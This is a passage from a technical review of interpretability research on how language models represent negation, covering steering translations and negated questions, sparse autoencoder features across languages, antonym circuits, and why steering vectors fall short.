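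French directions transferred worst. They added negation to only 45% to 81% of Vietnamese sentences. In Llama, the French direction removed 95% of French negations but only 43% of English ones and 49% of Chinese ones. Word order may be part of the reason. The researchers took the activation at the verb, where the model has access only to the text up to that point. At "aimons" in "Nous n'aimons pas cette chanson", it has read "n'" but not yet "pas". In the other three languages, it has read the whole negation by then. If this explanation is right, a French direction taken from a later token should transfer better.

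For English sentences, the directions were nearly identical whether the instruction asked for Vietnamese, French or Chinese, with cosine similarities of about 0.99 or higher.

The directions from different source languages were less alike, with cosines between 0.48 and 0.82. That is still a lot of overlap in a space with thousands of dimensions. The random vectors in the control experiment had cosines of at most 0.06 with d. A cosine of 0.65 means one direction's projection onto the other keeps about 42% of its squared length. So the languages share a substantial component, and the flip rates suggest that this component causes most of the flips.

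For each Gemma model, these cosines exclude one coordinate of the residual stream that is far larger than the rest. In Gemma 3-12B, this coordinate accounts for 84% to 93% of the squared length of d, and including it raises the average cosine between languages from 0.673 to 0.965. A large shared coordinate can raise the cosine even when the other coordinates differ. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, although their second coordinates have opposite signs. When the researchers set the oversized coordinate to zero and restored d to its original length, the flip rates changed by less than one percentage point on average, so the coordinate contributes little to the steering.

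### Longer sentences

Short sentences written by a language model are an easy test, so Nguyen and colleagues also used longer ones from FLORES-200, a translation benchmark, such as one about someone who testified by videolink from an air force base. For each sentence, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a version with the opposite polarity in all four languages, and another model checked it. This time they edited only the main clause, where the polarity differs. The table gives the range of results across the four source languages. The directions again came from the short English sentences.

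| Model | Negation added | Negation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 91.2–95.4% | 99.0–99.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.2–88.4% | 97.6–98.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 58.4–85.6% | 65.0–94.9% |

A language model judged these outputs, and it accepted more of them than human judges did. Of 1,728 outputs from Gemma 3-4B, it accepted 106 that the humans rejected and rejected only three that they accepted. Based on the human judgments, the overall success rate would be roughly 88% instead of 94%.

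The sentences are also easier than ordinary text because it's clear what "not" applies to. The researchers kept 216 of 795 candidates, dropping those that couldn't be negated naturally, left the scope of the negation unclear, or failed a check in any of the four languages. The results therefore provide little evidence about sentences where the scope is unclear.

### Subtracting "not" from a question

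Yoon and colleagues tried something similar with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They compared the activations at the last position of the prompt for each question with and without the negation. For each layer, they averaged the differences within each of their six benchmarks and then across the benchmarks. This again gives a negation direction, though it covers four forms of negation and questions on very different subjects.

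In Gemma 3-12B, the individual differences were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to the overall direction at layer 22. If every question had that same cosine, about 73% of each difference's squared length would lie along the overall direction, and the other 27% would be specific to the question.

The true overlap could be smaller than 0.853. The researchers don't mention correcting for oversized coordinates, and in the same model, one such coordinate raised the similarity between languages from 0.673 to 0.965. That measurement was at a different layer and token, so it's uncertain how much the coordinate affects the overlap, but recomputing the overlap without it would be easy.

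To test whether the model uses the direction, the researchers subtracted β times d from the activation at the last position while the model processed the negated prompt. At β = 1, this removes the average effect of "not" on that position. They made the edit once, in one layer, and again used only questions where negation had worked. Gemma returned to its original answer, such as "Madrid", in at most 48.6% of cases, with the best results around layer 25. If d carried the whole effect of "not", Gemma should have done so every time.

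The researchers repeated the test in three other models, which the translation study also used. The next table compares the results of the two studies. The second column gives the removal rate for short English sentences. The other columns show how often the model gave its original answer to a negated question. They cover no edit, a single edit at β = 1, and a follow-up on factual questions that repeated the edit for each new token of the answer.

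| Model | Negation removed in translation | Original answer, no edit | Original answer, single edit | Original answer, repeated edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 88.0% | 13.8% | 40.1% | 50.4% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 95.0% | 4.6% | 41.8% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 91.0% | 19.6% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.0% | 1.1% | 11.6% | 11.1% |

The third column should be close to zero, since the researchers selected questions where the answer had changed. They don't explain why it reaches 19.6% in Llama. Perhaps they matched answers more loosely in this experiment than when selecting the questions, or the models answered differently on a second run. Either way, only the increase over this column can count as an effect of the single edit. The follow-up used a different set of questions, so its figures have no such baseline.

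Llama's failure to respond to the single edit probably has more to do with the layer than with negation. The researchers made that edit in layer 24, but in a sweep of all layers it worked best at layer 13. This fits the finding by Zhou and colleagues that negation reaches the last position of the base version of Llama around layer 14. The follow-up used layer 14, where the edit moved Llama's preference 21.0% of the way back towards the original answer, compared with −1.2% at layer 24. Few answers changed, but the direction clearly had an effect.

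Qwen3.5-9B is the more convincing case of resistance. In the follow-up, its preference moved only 5.0% of the way back, at layer 16, and the single edit in layer 24 moved it by 0.5%. Yet it was among the easiest models to steer in translation, where addition and removal both succeeded in at least 93% of cases in every language.

None of these experiments adds the direction d to an affirmative question, so half of the two-part standard is still untested for questions. Adding d would be the more demanding test, because subtracting it from a negated question only has to restore an answer that the model already favors without "not". Adding d to "What is the capital of Spain?" would have to make the model replace "Madrid" with another city.

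### How far the two results can be compared

The two experiments differ in how much they change as well as in task, so the gap between 95.0% and 41.8% in Gemma 3-12B may not come only from the difference between translation and question answering. Nguyen and colleagues add at least twice the average difference, d, to every token in the source sentence. If "We will finish the chapter tonight." has seven tokens, strength 4 adds 28 copies of d. In the runs shown in the table, Yoon and colleagues subtract one copy at one token. They also tried larger multiples, which may account for the highest figure of 48.6%, but always at the last position.

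Editing only the last position leaves the negation in place at all the earlier tokens. These include words such as "the capital of", which the negation reaches first, according to *How Language Models Compute Negation*. After a single edit, later layers could therefore copy the negation from these tokens again. In translation, the edit applies to the whole source sentence before most of the later layers have read from it.

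In "She is not at the store", "She" and "is" come before "not", so the negation can't affect their activations, but the broad edit changes them as much as it changes the rest. The high flip rates therefore show that pushing hard along d is enough to make a model translate a sentence as if it had the opposite polarity, but they don't show that "not" normally has its effect by making the same change. The smaller edit in the question experiments is closer to what the word itself does, at least on average.

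Both measures of success compare the edited output with what the same model produces for the opposite prompt, so they differ less than they seem to. The scoring is more lenient for translations, which can pass with somewhat different wording, than for answers, which have to mean the same as the original one. But the human judges confirmed nearly all the flips among Gemma 3-4B's short sentences, so lenient scoring can't account for a gap of this size.

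The choice of settings also favored translation. Nguyen and colleagues searched for a good layer in each model, then a good strength for each language. Yoon and colleagues averaged over six benchmarks to get one direction per layer, and their tabulated results come from fixed layers that weren't the best for every model. A separate direction for each type of question might well work better.

The tasks may also explain why a fixed vector has less effect on negated questions than on translation. The models keep a sentence's polarity in at least 93% of ordinary translations, while the best model on the negated questions changed its answer only 62.6% of the time. A translator can carry over "not" like any other word, but answering a negated question depends on working out what the "not" rules out.

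On this evidence, polarity in translation can be steered, contrary to the claim that negation resists steering. Models from three families responded to a single direction, which worked both ways, and much of the effect carried over to languages not used to make it. Steering may also work in other tasks. Tariq and colleagues report that they inverted the logical state of Gemma 2-27B on prompts with made-up words, using a few features in layer 10.

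For questions, the claim has some support but hasn't been fully tested. One direction at one position carries part of the effect of "not" in the Gemma models and very little of it in Qwen3.5-9B, but we don't know what would happen if the edit covered the whole question. A simple test would be to run the translation procedure on the capital questions, subtracting the direction from every token of the negated version and adding it to every token of the affirmative one. Answers to the edited affirmative questions would need closer scoring than a flip rate, which could count a stock answer as a flip.

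## Do sparse autoencoders find a feature for "not"?

Steering with an average difference shows that the difference matters, but not whether it consists of one component or hundreds. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help because it rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features. It learns these features from ordinary text, without labels marking which sentences contain "not".

A feature could be related to negation in several ways. Take the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A marker feature would be active on the word "not". A context feature would be active on "amphibian", because that word is inside the negated phrase. An alternatives feature would be active near the end of the prompt and raise the scores of words such as "dog" and "mammal". All three would be less active if "indeed" replaced "not", so comparing their activity on the two prompts wouldn't be enough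 to distinguish them. One also has to look at which words activate the feature and how it affects the output.

### One feature can flip a translation

Nguyen and colleagues looked for single features in three of the models whose translations they had steered. They used published SAEs with about 16,000 features for Gemma 3-4B, 32,000 for Llama 3.1-8B and 64,000 for Qwen3.5-9B. The search had four steps:

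1. In each layer, rank the features by how much more active they are at the negated verb or adjective than at the same word in the affirmative sentence. For feature k, the score δₖ is its average coefficient in the negated sentences minus its average in the affirmative ones.
2. Steer English sentences with a weighted sum of the ten highest-ranked features, and keep the layers where this adds and removes negation well.
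3. In those layers, steer with each of the ten features separately.
4. Choose the best feature for each model and test it on new sentences in all four languages.

Only ten layers passed the second step (three in Gemma, five in Qwen and two in Llama), which left 100 features to test one at a time. Few of them had much control over polarity, even though they ranked among the features most responsive to negation. A feature can therefore respond reliably to "not" and still have little influence on the translation.

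The table gives the flip rates for the chosen features, with the percentage of successful additions first and removals second.

| Source language | Gemma 3-4B, layer 4, feature 331 | Qwen3.5-9B, layer 10, feature 43677 | Llama 3.1-8B, layer 13, feature 12611 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.0 / 91.0 | 97.0 / 95.0 | 83.8 / 91.0 |
| Vietnamese | 91.0 / 95.9 | 93.0 / 93.9 | 72.0 / 57.1 |
| French | 97.0 / 95.0 | 99.0 / 97.0 | 87.0 / 92.0 |
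| Chinese | 95.0 / 94.8 | 96.0 / 97.8 | 90.0 / 82.3 |

The features also worked in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, with rates of at least 86.9% in Gemma and Qwen and at least 77.2% in Llama. A lucky choice of features can't explain these results, because the researchers chose all three using English alone.

Llama's feature does worst in Vietnamese, where it also activates less often. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this could explain its weak control. However, the same feature removed negation from at least 91.6% of the longer Vietnamese sentences adapted from a translation benchmark, compared with 57.1% of the short ones. The longer sentences had a more lenient judge, and the edit covered only their main clause, but these differences seem too small to explain the whole gap. Knowing how often the feature activates in the longer sentences would help explain the rest.

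### A feature compared with a simple average

The single features and the negation direction d, which is the average difference between negated and affirmative activations, are closely related. If we add up the directions fₖ of all the features, weighted by their scores δₖ, we get

Σₖ δₖfₖ = d − (e_neg − e_aff),

where e_neg and e_aff are the SAE's average reconstruction errors on the negated and affirmative sentences. A perfect SAE would give back d exactly. Steering with one feature therefore uses one term of this sum, rescaled to the length of the push that worked best with d. The two successes aren't independent evidence for a representation of negation, but they do show that one term can do most of the work.

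The next table averages the addition and removal rates over the four languages.

| Model | Average difference | Single feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 93.0 / 94.0 | 94.8 / 94.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.3 / 94.9 | 96.3 / 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 90.7 / 89.1 | 83.2 / 80.6 |

The average difference had an advantage in this comparison because it used a separate direction and strength for each language, but the single feature still matched it in Gemma and Qwen. On the longer sentences, where both methods relied on English alone, Qwen's feature was better than the average difference at adding negation, with 95.8% against 88.4% in French and 95.3% against 84.2% in Chinese.

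The two pushes may not be equally strong even when their lengths match, though. In Gemma 3-4B, a single coordinate accounts for 86% to 93% of the squared length of d at layer 10, but has almost no effect on polarity. If the same is true at layer 4, and the feature's direction doesn't contain that coordinate, the feature pushes roughly three times as hard as d in the dimensions that affect polarity.

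These results bear on a wider dispute over how well SAEs work for steering. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, cite earlier evidence that SAEs are worse at fine-grained steering than simple methods such as an average difference. They also warn that researchers often have to set features far outside their normal range, which can make a model repeat one token endlessly. Nguyen and colleagues call the question contested and cite two papers that defend SAEs. Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right features, and Jørgensen and Hansen argue that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

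Most candidate negation features failed and a few worked very well, which fits Arad and colleagues' argument. The search used the same labeled sentence pairs that give d directly, and then took many rounds of testing, so someone who only wants to flip translations gains little from it. The main benefit of a feature is that researchers can read its coefficient at every word and see what activates it.

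### Which words activate the features

Nguyen and colleagues counted the words on which each feature was active in 150 negated and 150 affirmative sentences per language. The table lists some of the most frequent ones in the negated sentences.

| Feature | English | French | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 331 | "not" (132), "cannot" (18) | "pas" (150), "ne" (118), "n" (32) | "không" (150) |
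| Qwen, 43677 | "not" (132), full stop (107), "the" (37) | "pas" (150), full stop (125), "ne" (118) | "không" (150), full stop (11) |
| Llama, 12611 | full stop (83), "the" (19), "read" (5) | "pas" (69), full stop (31), "le" (9) | "thích" ("like", 3) |

None of these words activated the features in the affirmative sentences. Gemma's feature looks like a marker feature that works across languages. Llama's is closer to a context feature, since in English it mostly responds to words after "not", including the negated verb. Qwen's responds to both the marker and what follows.

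The labels slightly oversimplify what the features respond to. Gemma's feature was also active on "tôi", the Vietnamese word for "I", equally often in affirmative and negated sentences. In Chinese, it was active on 很 ("very") in 41 affirmative sentences. This word often appears where the negation marker would go, so the feature may partly track that position.

The counts also understate activity on verbs and adjectives. "Not" recurs in every sentence but the word it negates varies, so no single verb can reach a high count. Gemma's feature must be active on some negated words, because the ranking measured activity only on those words. A fairer summary would give the share of negated words that activate each feature and how strongly they activate it.

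It's also uncertain whether the context features follow the scope of a negation. Each test sentence has only one clause, and "not" applies to its main verb or adjective. Activity on the final full stop could therefore indicate that the full stop belongs to a negated clause, that the sentence contains a negation, or that a negation came a few words earlier. Testing "The man who does not own the car is my neighbor" would separate these possibilities, because a feature that tracks scope should be inactive on its full stop.

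### A detector doesn't have to negate anything

An SAE describes an activation that the model has already computed. In the simplest design, it calculates a feature's coefficient as

c = ReLU(w·h + b),

where h is the activation and w and b are learned. The coefficient measures how strongly a pattern is present. It doesn't show how the model produced the pattern or what later layers do with it.

Steering doesn't settle whether a feature performs negation either, even when it reverses the meaning. The small circuit described earlier computes |x + p| − 1, where x is the truth of the affirmative claim and p is +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. An SAE might find a feature for p. Adding 2 to p in a negated sentence changes the output from −1 to +1 when the claim is true, and from +1 to −1 when it is false. This fixed edit undoes the negation in both cases, but the feature only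 controls whether the circuit negates x, while the absolute value performs the negation.

Translation may require even less than this, since a model can preserve polarity without computing what the sentence excludes. A feature that supplies the polarity would be enough to pass the flip test.

The edit is also quite different from switching a feature off, because Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the same large vector at every token of the source sentence, including those where the feature was inactive. At those tokens, the edit amounts to giving the feature a negative coefficient, which an SAE never does. One could instead subtract only cf, the feature's actual contribution at each token. If the translation then lost its negation, the model would depend on the feature. If the negation remained, the model would have other sources for the same information, which the original edit would have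 overridden.

### Do languages share negation features?

According to Nguyen and colleagues, Brinkmann and colleagues identified features associated with negation in two models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, but found that languages shared them only weakly. Brinkmann and colleagues themselves report that the amount of overlap between languages was mostly similar in the two models, and that negative polarity was one of the few exceptions. How much languages share these features therefore seems to depend on the model as well.

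The researchers studied 23 languages, using sentences in which linguists had labeled properties such as number, tense and polarity. For each property and language, they summed the layer 16 activations of all the tokens in a sentence and trained a probe on the total. They then estimated how much each SAE feature affected the probe's output and kept the 32 most influential. To compare two languages, they divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one list. The overlap reached about 50% for some properties, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

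This measure can be very low even when languages share a powerful feature. If two lists of 32 have k features in common, the overlap is

k / (64 − k).

If the two lists share one feature, their overlap is 1/63, or less than 2%, even if that feature is at the top of both. An overlap of 50% requires about 21 shared features. So weak overall sharing is compatible with one feature that controls negation in every language.

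Several other differences in method point the same way:

- **Sentences.** Nguyen and colleagues used pairs that differ only in polarity and allowed one marker per language, excluding French "jamais" ("never") and Chinese 没, for example. Naturally occurring sentences contain more varied negation, and words that merely accompany it can influence a probe.
- **Position.** Adding up all the tokens can drown out a feature that is active only on "not". Ranking features at the negated word avoids this.
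- **Layer.** In Llama 3.1-8B, the ten-feature test worked only in layers 4 and 13. Brinkmann and colleagues looked at layer 16 of the slightly older Llama-3-8B, with a different SAE.
- **Target.** They ranked features by their effect on a probe, while Nguyen and colleagues chose features by their effect on translations.

The last difference may matter most. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on the probe had little effect on what the model wrote. They steered translations with single features, but only to change tense, gender and number.

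The difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement, but nobody has run both methods on the same model. One could apply the overlap measure at layer 13 of Llama 3.1-8B and check where feature 12611 ranks in each language. If it ranked near the top in every language while the rest of the lists differed, both findings would be correct.

### "No", "never", "fail" and "un-"

A feature that is active only on "not" and its translations could be tracking a small set of words. Tariq and colleagues report a more general response in Gemma 2-27B, where the layer-10 features they found with made-up words were active for "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-". Their abstract doesn't include activation rates or the number of features.

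The range of expressions is impressive because it includes "fail", which has no negative marker. If the features also stay inactive for a word such as "manage" in the same sentences, they must respond to some aspect of meaning. They would still not distinguish some expressions, such as "unhappy" and "not happy".

Tariq and colleagues call these features generalized semantic operators and contrast them with features that merely detect words. The evidence from different negative expressions doesn't establish that the features are operators. A feature that responds to "no", "fail" and "un-" alike is a better detector because it ignores spelling, but it could still only record that a negation is present.

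The researchers' interventions are more relevant. They inverted the model's logical state by editing the features, and disabling features in early layers weakened later representations by about 40%. Later computation therefore depends on these features, but it would also depend on a polarity signal that some other component combines with the content. Evidence of an operator would have to show that the features themselves produce different changes for different made-up words.

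### Features for the alternatives

Zhou and colleagues searched closer to the answer. Attention outputs in the middle layers of Llama 3.1-8B promote words such as "solid" after "not gas", and the researchers wanted to know how later MLP layers turn these into a final answer. They measured how much each component x directly supports the correct answer over the wrong one, for example "dog" over "frog". Call this C(x). The component's score is

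C(x on the negated prompt) − C(x on the affirmative prompt).

They also computed a version that compares the normal negated run with one in which attention can't bring in information from the rest of the prompt. They took the ten highest-scoring MLP layers from each comparison and kept those on both lists, roughly layers 17 to 25. They then used SAEs to split the output of these layers into features, scored the features the same way, and inspected the top ones by hand.

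They examined 50 features for each of about 20 prompts and found 13 interpretable features that promoted suitable alternatives, covering only eight of the prompts. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, one feature promoted "Win", "Windows" and ".exe". For "not biodegradable", the promoted words included "plastic", "trash" and "litter", and for things that are not gases at room temperature, they included "metal" and "silver".

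In the other cases, the features made no sense or the SAE's reconstruction error accounted for the whole effect. Suppose an MLP layer raises "dog" by 3 points relative to "frog". If the features together contribute nothing and the error term contributes all 3, the SAE can't explain how the layer produces the effect. The missing part may use features that the SAE never learned, or it may have a form that a short sum of fixed directions can't capture.

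The 13 features are evidence that some MLP layers promote alternatives, but they probably aren't features for negation. A feature that promotes "Windows" and ".exe" is likely to be about Windows, and should be active in any text on the subject. In the prompt about operating systems, an earlier computation must have identified Windows as relevant because it isn't open source. A useful test would be whether the same feature responds to "operating systems that are proprietary", which has a similar meaning but no "not".

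The selection method also makes it more likely that some features will promote words of the right kind, because it picks features that support the correct answer over the wrong one. It could miss suppression, too, as the logit lens can with attention outputs. A feature that merely supports "frog" less under negation would rank highly, but a person looking for alternatives to amphibians might dismiss it because "frog" is still at the top of its list.

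### Replacing "opposite of" with "synonym of"

Asking for the opposite of a word is a useful comparison with negation because both operations apply to many different contents. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, handles prompts in English, French and Chinese that ask for the opposite of "small".

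The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features instead of an SAE. An SAE reconstructs an activation, while a transcoder learns to reproduce what the MLP layers compute, so its features can stand in for steps of the computation. They then traced how the features influence one another and the model's answer.

They found separate groups of features for the operation (finding an antonym), the content ("small") and the language. The antonym features were active in the middle layers, at the last position of the prompt. To test these features, they suppressed them and activated ones taken from an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small". The model then gave a synonym in the appropriate language for all three prompts. Features that promote "large" became weaker, while the features for "small" stayed the same. Separately, replacing the features for "small" with features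 for "hot" made the model give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.

This is stronger evidence about an operation than the negation studies provide, because the researchers changed the operation and the content separately. However, they report the swap to synonyms only for "small". Applying the same edit to "hot" and "rich" would test whether it works for other content. The edit was also unnaturally strong. It used six times the activation that the synonym features have in a synonym prompt, and it began to work at about four times that activation.

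Suppressing the antonym features isn't simply the reverse of activating the synonym features. If the two operations were opposite ends of one axis, the two groups' directions would have strongly negative inner products with each other. The directions the transcoder uses to detect them all had positive inner products, and the lowest inner product among the directions it writes was only slightly negative. An operation and its apparent reverse can therefore have largely separate representations.

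"The opposite of" states the task explicitly and usually has one obvious answer, whereas "not small" can mean "medium" as well as "large". In a longer sentence, the model also has to work out which words "not" applies to. A method that succeeds with antonyms therefore wouldn't necessarily find a complete circuit for negation. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

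In this case, the method misses the central step because it keeps the attention patterns fixed from the original run, while the antonym features seem to produce "large" by changing which tokens attention heads attend to. The method can show that "small" and the antonym features are involved and that the output is "large", but not how attention connects them. A search for negation features could have the same gap, because part of the effect of "not" in Gemma 3-12B also comes from a change in attention.

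## Why does steering fall short of what "not" does?

Whether steering falls short depends on what researchers are trying to achieve. They may have at least four different aims when they steer negation, and each can fail in a way that looks like success.

| Aim | Success | Similar-looking failure |
|---|---|---|
| Make a sentence contain "not" | "She is at the store" becomes "She is not at the store" | The negation attaches to the wrong part of the sentence |
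| Change an answer | The model answers "What is the capital of Spain?" as if the question contained "not" | It names the same stock city for every country |
| Reverse a truth judgment | The model judges true statements false and false ones true | It judges every statement false |
| Negate a concept by subtracting its vector | "France" becomes "not France" | The model merely talks less about France |

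Steering usually achieves the first aim in translation, but for questions, subtracting the average effect of "not" restored the original answer in at most 48.6% of cases in Gemma 3-12B. Reversing truth judgments with a constant vector is harder because true and false statements have to move in opposite directions.

Subtracting a concept is not the same as negating it. Suppose a model represents words on three axes: being a country, being France and being Poland. "France" is (1, 1, 0), "Poland" is (1, 0, 1) and "teaspoon" is (0, 0, 0). If the model scores each word by its dot product with the current activation, an activation of (1, 1, 0) gives "France" 2, "Poland" 1 and "teaspoon" 0. After subtracting the whole "France" vector, the activation is (0, 0, 0) and all three words score 0, because the edit has removed the idea of a country along with France.

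To get "some country other than France", the experimenter has to leave the country axis unchanged and push the France axis below zero. An activation of (1, −1, 0) gives Poland 1 and the other two words 0. Hermann and colleagues proposed this division into domain and value for word vectors, but a single concept vector doesn't provide it.

Even then, subtracting a concept doesn't make the model deny it. "Paris is not in France" is a claim about France, so a model needs its representation of France to write the sentence. If that representation is weakened, the model is more likely to write about something else. People probably confuse subtraction with negation because some concepts have opposites. Subtracting positive sentiment can produce negative sentiment, which looks like negation, but France has no opposite.

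### One vector for many answers

A steering vector is the same for every question, but the answer to exclude is Madrid in one and Paris in another. The vector can work only if later layers combine it with the rest of the question.

Models can do this in other tasks. In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) averaged a model's activations over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as "hot:cold, old:", and added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it processed a new word. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the vector for antonyms produced the right antonym 20.54% of the time, and the one for capitals produced the right capital 32.04% of the time. These figures rose to 31.20% and 63.90% when the model's general average activation was subtracted from the vectors before they were added. The antonym vector can't contain the antonym of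 every word, so GPT-J must compute each one from the word it is given. Steering was most effective in layers 9 to 16 of 28, which leaves many later layers for that computation.

The average effect of "not" seems to act in a similar way. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted three times this average effect from the last position in Gemma 3-12B, both attention and MLP outputs in later layers moved back towards their values for the affirmative question. So the layers after the edit do part of the content-specific computation, in response to a signal that many questions share.

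Another part of the effect of "not" arises earlier. Zhou and colleagues found that some middle-layer attention outputs already promote "solid" after "not gas". Averaging these outputs over many prompts removes most of the information about which words to promote, because those words differ from prompt to prompt. A constant vector should therefore capture less and less of the effect of "not" as the model gets closer to an answer.

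An experimenter could test this explanation by subtracting each question's own difference at the last position instead of the average. If that restored the original answer no more often than subtracting the average does, missing content couldn't be the problem. The test would have to use a middle layer, because the next token depends only on the last position's activation in the final layer, and replacing it there would restore the answer trivially.

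### Editing after the signal has spread

A perfect direction could still fail if the experimenter applies it in only one place. Suppose one unit of a negation signal arrives at the last position in each of layers 20, 23 and 26, and a component in the layer after each of these acts on the total so far. An edit subtracts all the signal present at the point where it is applied.

| Edit | Signal that layers 21, 24 and 27 read | Share of the effect removed |
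|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3 | 0% |
| After layer 20 | 0, 1, 2 | 50% |
| After layer 23 | 1, 0, 1 | 67% |
| After layer 26 | 1, 2, 0 | 50% |
| After all three | 0, 0, 0 | 100% |

An edit at an early layer misses what arrives later, and an edit at a late layer can't undo what earlier components have already done. Editing a middle layer works best of any single-layer edit, but it removes only two-thirds of the effect.

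The results for Gemma 3-12B fit this pattern, since negation affects the last position most through layers 22 to 25 and the edit works best around layer 25. The edit also leaves the negation in place at earlier words. In translation, Nguyen and colleagues edit every token of the source sentence and succeed far more often, but their task is easier and their edit is much stronger.

If editing the whole question in several layers still restored few of the original answers, that would count against this explanation. The experimenter would have to subtract only the signal that is new in each layer, to avoid removing the same part twice.

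Missing content and late editing would each make a single edit work only partly, so the existing results don't distinguish between them. An experiment could do so by comparing two edits. The first would subtract each question's own difference at the last position only, and the second would subtract the average difference from every token. If only the first restored "Madrid", the problem would be the use of an average; if only the second did, it would be the location of the edit.

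### Helping the answer that is already ahead

A vector may also have a different effect from the one its label suggests. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that many directions labelled as correctness, safety or bias actually follow the model's own preferences. They call the set of continuations that lead to an answer its "answer basin", and the total probability of those continuations the answer's mass. If a model can reach "12" by several lines of reasoning, the mass of "12" is the sum of their probabilities.

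They tested this in Gemma 3-4B, in the base version, using two multiple-choice benchmarks: BBQ, about social bias, and SafetyBench, about safety. They proceeded as follows:

1. Save the activation at the end of each answer, for a correct and a wrong answer to the same question.
2. Subtract the wrong answer's activation from the correct one's, and average over many questions to get a vector v.
3. Divide the test questions into those where the model already finds the correct answer likelier and those where it finds the wrong one likelier.
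4. Add the same v in both groups and measure how much the log-probability of each answer changes, adjusted for its length.

The vector was meant to favor correct answers, but on both benchmarks the answer that was already ahead gained more. This was the correct answer in the first group and the wrong answer in the second.

Suppose, for example, that steering squares the odds between two answers. A correct answer that starts at 70% would rise to about 84%, but one that starts at 30% would fall to about 16%. On a benchmark where the model is usually right, the steering vector would look like a vector for correctness.

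The source of the vector helps explain the result. If the model usually prefers the correct answers, "correct minus wrong" is also "preferred minus rejected", and averaging can't separate correctness from preference. Yu and colleagues built two vectors using the same labels, one from questions where the model preferred the correct answer and one from questions where it preferred the wrong answer. The vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions in a two-dimensional projection.

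Probes had the same problem. One probe was trained only on wrong answers, to tell the more likely ones from the less likely ones. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it still picked the correct answer 78.0% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B. A probe trained on pairs of answers with the largest gaps in probability reached 79.4%.

None of these experiments involves negation, and the results for questions don't fit this explanation well. Yoon and colleagues steered only questions where negation had worked, so "Paris" was ahead of "Madrid" before the edit, yet Gemma 3-12B often returned to "Madrid" after it. A vector that strengthened the leading answer would have kept "Paris" in front. One that weakened the existing preference would have brought the two closer without putting "Madrid" first, unless the edit overshot.

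This argument has a gap because the model favored the alternative in every question selected. The experiment should also include questions where the model still answers "Madrid" despite the "not". If subtracting the negation direction helps whichever answer is leading, it should help "Paris" in the original questions and "Madrid" in the new ones. If the direction carries negation, subtracting it should help "Madrid" in both sets.

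### When the training differences disagree

An average poorly summarizes differences that point in many directions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Earlier research had found that steering worked well on only some of these sets, and that it could move individual answers the wrong way even when the average effect was good.

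For each behavior, Braun compared the difference within each training pair, δᵢ, with their average d:

agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ (δᵢ·d) / (|δᵢ||d|).

An agreement of 1 means that every difference points the same way. Steering was more reliable for behaviors with higher agreement, and also when the activations for the two kinds of answer were better separated along d. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior.

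Some of this relationship could come from the length of the vector. If every δᵢ has length one, the agreement is exactly the length of their average, because

(1/N) Σᵢ δᵢ·d / |d| = d·d / |d| = |d|.

An agreement of 0.2 therefore gives a vector a quarter as long as an agreement of 0.8. With the same multiplier, the behavior with lower agreement gets a much weaker push. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, vectors from questions with larger probability gaps were longer and steered more strongly, and giving the vectors equal lengths removed much of the difference in strength. A fair test of Braun's explanation would compare vectors of equal length.

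Disagreement doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for negated questions. An average agreement of 0.853 in Gemma 3-12B should make steering reliable, but more than half the questions kept their new answer. However, an oversized coordinate may have inflated the average agreement.

If this explanation is right, then within one model, the questions whose own difference is closest in direction to the average should also be the easiest to steer. If they weren't, disagreement would have little to do with the failures, however well it predicts which behaviors can be steered in general.

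Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts for the same behaviors. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but had similar success. A model may therefore have a range of directions that work for a behavior, rather than a single correct one. The negation directions from different languages could be another example.

### Mentioning what to avoid

A sentence that negates Y usually has to mention Y, which may activate it. In people, trying not to think of something can make it come to mind more easily, which psychologists call ironic rebound. Mann and colleagues looked for this effect in nine models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. They wrote 5,000 prompts, each with a topic, an instruction not to mention a word X, and then up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. They then measured the probability that the next word would be X.

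Their main measure compares this probability with its value after the longest distractors:

Δ(ℓ) = log₂ P(X | ℓ) − average of log₂ P(X | longest 5%),

where ℓ is the length of the distracting text. If X is four times as likely right after the instruction as after the longest distractors, Δ is 2 bits. Positive values count as rebound.

Most models showed rebound immediately after the instruction, but GPT-OSS-20B showed little or even the reverse. Rebound was strongest with distracting text on the same topic and weakest with repetition of the surrounding text. The researchers also disabled attention heads one at a time and found that 15 to 20 heads, mostly in the middle layers, typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Heads in the early layers tended to make X less likely.

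But this measure doesn't show that "do not" backfires. Any word is more likely to recur soon after it appears than a thousand tokens later, so "mention X" could produce the same curve. The study's neutral condition doesn't rule this out, because it removes the mention of X along with the rest of the instruction. Isolating the effect of "not" requires a comparison prompt that asks the model to include X.

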